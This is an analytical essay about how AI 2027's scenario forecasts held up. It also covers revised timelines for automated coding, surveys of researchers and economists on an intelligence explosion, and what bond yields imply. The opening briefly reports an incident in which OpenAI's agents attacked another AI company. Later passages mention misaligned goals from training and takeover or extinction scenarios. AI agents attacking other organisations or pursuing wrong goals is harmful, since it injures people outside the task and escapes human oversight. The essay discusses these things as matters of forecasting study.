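Their largest miss was on a survey measure of how much AI matters to the public, which had not moved. The authors wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year before. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) replied that their impression came from an unrepresentative set of people. The reader argued that most of the public had ignored or dismissed as hype the recent Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another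 AI company. One author agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the survey over the authors' impressions.

### The specific predictions

The authors say most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 held up. AI agents appeared, struggled to find a mass market and became useful to programmers. Some of these predictions were safe bets, and the authors admit this about one passage, which was already true when they published it.

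The predictions about who leads have done worse. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February 2026 its authors estimated a lead of zero to two months among the top American companies. A commenter on the grading doubted that any company was ahead overall, since different companies lead in different areas.

AI 2027 has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but in August the AI 2027 team saw no sign of this either. The predicted gap of six months between the best American and Chinese models looks about right, though the measurement is loose. The team first reported a gap of about four months on one index and later changed this to seven.

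These errors affect the ending. In the story, OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to stop using Agent-4 because a pause could give China the lead. With American rivals weeks behind, a company that paused alone would also lose its lead to them, which might make pausing harder. But no single company's decision would settle the outcome, whereas OpenBrain's nearly does in the scenario.

### Revised dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland now forecast a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of the year. AI Productivity (2026) reports that Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both medians moved slightly earlier again in August.

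The August update also added a simpler way to estimate the date, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

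The starting data matter here. With an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound because of a METR study, the same calculation gives 44 months and an end date in 2030. Raising the final level from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. This is an improvement on a curve that ignores its starting point, but uplift is hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic staff suggest a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of only two months, shorter than those the authors use. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the rise may come from the change of method.

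Two other methods, based on time horizons and on company revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose the inputs to all three methods themselves and acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the result of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift figures.

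The model now also includes the time needed to retrain an AI with newly discovered algorithms, which it previously left out. This is the generation time that Ord emphasises, and including it makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. The forecasts also now assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so if the automated coder arrived late because governments or companies deliberately slowed development, that would not count against the forecasts.

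In July 2026, the same team released *AI 2040: Plan A*, another scenario, in which the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion and superintelligence arrives in 2040. It describes what the team thinks should happen, so 2040 is not their new forecast. They have published no grading or timelines update since 16 August. The AI Futures Project's latest post, from 2 October, is about Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

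### Pace and mechanism

Dividing the time the scenario allows for a milestone by the pace of progress relative to the scenario gives a revised date. The authors take the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication, as the scenario's date for the automated coder. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the milestone takes 2.33 years and arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028.

This calculation assumes that everything slows by the same proportion. AI 2027 bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mainly on existing trends in computing, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 it adds acceleration from AI doing AI research, and it warns that this part is much less predictable. If AI helps research less than the scenario assumes, the later steps will slip further behind schedule than the earlier ones.

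Somebody who expected the same trends to continue without acceleration could have made almost the same predictions for 2025. Even a perfect score would therefore have been little evidence about whether the loop will accelerate, and no evidence about a theft of model weights or a choice between two endings. The grading also doesn't test the claim those endings depend on, that training will give advanced AI the wrong goals. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted that alignment, unlike a benchmark score, has no agreed measure yet.

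AI's speed-up of AI research is the most relevant part of the record, because it is the feedback loop itself, but it is also among the lowest-scoring. One of the graders told Second Thoughts that the low mark mostly reflects a lower estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, not slower growth since. If so, the loop started weaker than AI 2027 assumed but may be strengthening about as fast as it predicted.

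Missing the scenario's dates does not alone refute its mechanism. At half the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in the autumn of 2028, and AI research could still accelerate from there. But defenders cannot postpone the dates indefinitely. The general claim would be much weaker if AI made researchers several times as productive and algorithms still improved no faster, or if uplift levelled off far below 20.

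The scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 can soon be checked. It predicts that by then AI will make algorithmic progress at the leading company 1.9 times as fast, and that the company will have revenue of $55 billion a year and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Time horizons will be less useful as a check, because progress at the scenario's speed would mean an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks under the original model, or about a year under its replacement, and both are far longer than any of METR's tasks. In February the authors doubted that the evidence at the end of 2026 would allow anyone to say with much confidence whether a takeoff will begin in 2027.

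## What forecasters, economists and markets expect

The AI Futures Project is one small team that grades its own work. Surveys collect the judgement of thousands of researchers, economists and practised forecasters, and bond prices reflect what investors will bet on. Most surveys cover only when AI will match people. A few cover the general claim that AI will then speed up technology or economic growth, and hardly any cover the specific claim that one project will outgrow the rest.

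### AI researchers on the intelligence explosion

AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In one question, which comes very close to the general claim, respondents rate how likely an argument is to be "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will accelerate technological progress, including progress in AI, and that in less than five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast. The table compares the answers from the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), with those in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

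| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 21% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% | 23% |

In both years 29% of respondents considered the argument likely to be right, and about half considered it unlikely. Only 299 people answered in 2023, so sampling error alone could move the 29% by five points either way. Still, the release of ChatGPT between the two rounds seems to have changed few minds about the feedback loop.

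AI Impacts asked another 298 researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent thought it unlikely (20%) that global technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, but likely (80%) within thirty years. The medians in 2016 were the same.

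A third group of 282 gave the chance of machines vastly better than people at all professions, with medians of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Both are lower than the figures for faster progress. Although the two groups contained different people, this suggests that many researchers expect the acceleration to come from large numbers of roughly human-level machines, which fits the general claim better than the story of one mind racing ahead. Experts already expected a gap of years or decades in a 2012–13 survey reported by Müller and Bostrom (2025) in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which put superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level AI.

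*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous developer but disagreed about what would follow. Academics doubted explosive growth more than staff at the leading companies did. Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for internal use. This is one of the few survey results that bear on the specific claim, because secrecy is one of the conditions for a lasting lead, although several companies could each keep a system secret without any of them gaining such a lead.

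The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". If each round is faster and better than the last, growth is faster than exponential, so some of the disagreement in this field is probably about words. In a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, 26% said that recursive self-improvement already exists and 21% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey's definition required only that a system help create a better version of itself, which could then repeat the process with little human help. People who agree on every fact about today's coding agents could still disagree about whether they meet that definition.

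### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

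| Round | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The dates in the right-hand column should therefore be no later than those beside them, but in 2024 the right-hand date was 56 years later. AI Impacts does not know why. The wording of the question affects the date far more than two years of progress in AI did, so neither column reliably predicts the year. The direction of change is more informative, because both dates moved earlier in every round.

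The method adds some uncertainty. AI Impacts fits a curve through three points from each respondent and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require choices. The low response rate (10% in 2024, 15% in 2023) is less worrying than it looks, because seniority made little difference to how many respondents expected an extremely bad outcome in 2023, even though researchers with more than 1,000 citations were about two thirds as likely as others to take part. It is more serious that the sample probably contains too few people with access to the newest systems, since the leading AI companies now publish little at these conferences.

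The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers and economists, alongside "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting on other questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The strict definition required AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

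These dates don't directly show whether forecasters expect a singularity. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2030 and steady growth afterwards, or human-level AI in 2080 and explosive growth that same year.

### Economic growth if AI advances fast

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a team led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago asked about economic growth directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants considered three scenarios for AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI completes years of research in days, produces prize-winning books and music, and can act as independently as a chief executive.

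On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. Swedroe (2026), in *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, adds these up and writes that 61% of economists expect moderate or rapid progress, which mistakes an average probability for a share of economists. If every economist gave the two scenarios a combined 61%, all of them would expect moderate or rapid progress.

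The growth forecasts are low. With no scenario assumed, the median was 2.5% a year, close to the historical trend. *How fast is AI going to develop?* (Klement, 2026) reports that assuming moderate progress added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Even with rapid progress, the median forecast exceeded 4% a year only among people who work in the AI industry. Five years at 4% would leave the economy about 7.5% larger than five years at 2.5%. Five years at 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, would make it 3.7 times its starting size.

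Chivers (2026) writes in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that the fastest scenarios could bring growth not seen since the Second World War. That must mean growth well above 4%, because American growth averaged more than 4% in the 1960s. A repeat of the wartime boom would still fall short of the explosion in the growth models unless it kept accelerating.

In the task model with σ at 0.5, growth of 4% requires the share of tasks left to people to shrink by only 2% a year, hardly faster than in the past. The economists expected labour-force participation to fall from 61.9% to 59.3% by 2030 in the rapid scenario, a loss of about one worker in 24. They evidently assume that firms will take years to give machines the work they can already do. That assumption is plausible for 2030, but it makes the forecasts weak evidence about 2040, when the same machines would have had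 a decade to spread.

In October 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that about 80% of each group it surveyed expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) compares this with a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions. From a 2026 level of a little over $32 trillion, that implies growth of roughly 8% a year. Even in Clark's scenario, then, growth through 2030 would be about a quarter of the rate that economists call explosive.

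One bet that comes closer to the general claim pays out if American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Arnold Kling interprets the odds as four to one against, which would make the bet fair if the chance were 20%. A single bet shows only that one person puts the chance at 20% or higher and another puts it at 20% or lower, which is much less information than a market price would give.

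### What bond prices imply

Bond prices combine the views of far more people, with far more at stake. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using them to test whether investors expect transformative AI. Their reasoning starts from a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

real rate = ρ + θg + h

Here ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and h is the yearly chance that everyone dies. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, and people who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. In both cases borrowers must offer higher rates to attract money. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If people were certain of 30% growth, the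 rate would rise to 31%, and a 5% yearly risk of extinction would add five percentage points.

The test therefore covers both good and bad outcomes but cannot distinguish between them. It also doesn't depend on who builds the AI, so it applies to explosive growth in general, and to a takeover only if it is fatal.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term real interest rates that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years. In 2025 thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds paid about 2.5% above inflation, compared with nearly 4% in the late 1990s, so their yields show no obvious sign that investors expect an explosion. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields tended to fall in the days and weeks around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, whereas growing belief in an explosion should raise them.

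But investors may see a substantial chance of an explosion without rates rising much. Suppose that θ is 1 and that a dollar repaid after an explosion or an extinction is worth almost nothing to its owner. A chance P of either event before the bond matures then adds −ln(1−P)/T to the yearly rate, where T is the bond's term in years.

| Chance of either event before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
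|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey round gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. If investors agreed and expected all of that risk to fall within thirty years, it would raise thirty-year interest rates by less than half a percentage point. Ordinary changes in government borrowing could hide an effect of that size. Current rates are strong evidence that investors do not think an explosion is likely within ten years, but weak evidence that they dismiss the possibility.

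Critics also dispute the formula's assumption that everyone shares in the growth. If the gains go to the owners of AI companies, other people who fear for their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. Investors who think the market is wrong can bet against long-term bonds, but they may lose money for years before others agree with them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that such investors need only wait until opinion changes, not until the AI arrives. This answer is reasonable, but investors must still guess when opinion will change.

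Higher interest rates would not prove that AI will be transformative either. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which can raise rates even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

### The forecasters' record

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems reached that standard in time. The superforecasters' good general record evidently did not help them with AI, and the experts did only slightly better. Over eight years, respondents to AI Impacts' surveys brought their date for human-level AI forward by nineteen years. This also suggests underestimation,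 although the single surprise of large language models may account for most of the shift.

Forecasts of economic effects have missed in the other direction. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 (recounted in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). Kurzweil's and Hanson's growth forecasts were also too high. People who forecast growth close to the trend have done better so far. But such forecasts would be right every year until an acceleration began, so their record cannot show that no acceleration is coming.

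The two kinds of error are compatible if weak links hold back the economy while AI improves, because a forecaster can then misjudge the next benchmark and still predict the next decade's growth correctly.

Opinion among people close to AI safety research changed abruptly in November 2026. On 5 November METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the reaction. Kokotajlo now thinks an intelligence explosion will probably come in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster could kill very large numbers of people or the government could be overthrown. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so if either happens that soon, it will come before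 the economic warning he predicted in 2018.

METR's finding is directly relevant to the general claim, and the speed-up is much larger than the one-third speed-up implied by Anthropic's earlier staff survey. If λ is still 0.6, doubling the pace takes about 3.2 times as much research effort. But METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, where AI research agents should help most. Outsiders can't check the result, because Anthropic redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive. One doubling of speed also doesn't show that the next will come sooner, which an explosion requires.

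The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the new forecasts correct an earlier failure to believe what the companies were already reporting. He puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. The size of the reaction suggests he is right that forecasters were late to update, because a doubling that METR measured over months of company data should not have surprised people who had been following the same trend.

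### Why economists and AI researchers disagree

In Karger's study, the groups gave fairly similar probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, though opinions within each group varied widely. The AI experts were somewhat more optimistic about progress than the superforecasters. The groups differed more clearly when they all assumed the same rapid progress, with industry staff expecting considerably more economic growth than the economists. They therefore disagree more about AI's effect on the economy than about how capable it will be by 2030.

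Klement suspects that people in the industry are partly promoting their own business. They have a financial interest, and only 27 of them took part. But they may also know about systems that outsiders haven't seen, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations. The panel's sceptics give reasons that economists would recognise. One told the Forecasting Research Institute, "Radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years," as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

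Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the groups also disagree because they start with different beliefs, and observes that they stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. Suppose an economist, looking at 150 years of steady growth, gives explosive growth a 1% chance, while an AI researcher gives it 50%. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one isn't. The economist should move to about 5% and the researcher to about 83%, so the gap between their estimates widens even though they interpret the evidence the same way.

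Fisher and Severini similarly argue that the dispute is more about the history of technology than about any technical fact. People disagree about how far ahead anyone can forecast, and about whether progress naturally accelerates or levels off. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't settle either question. The growth models also depend on whether AI can do research without people, and knowing economics isn't enough to settle that.

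Some people have begun to work across this divide. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including the economist Anton Korinek, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their collaboration shows that serious people in several fields think the possibility is worth preparing for. But they are not a random sample of any of those fields, and surveys that come closer to one still find most researchers unconvinced that the explosion would take less than five years.
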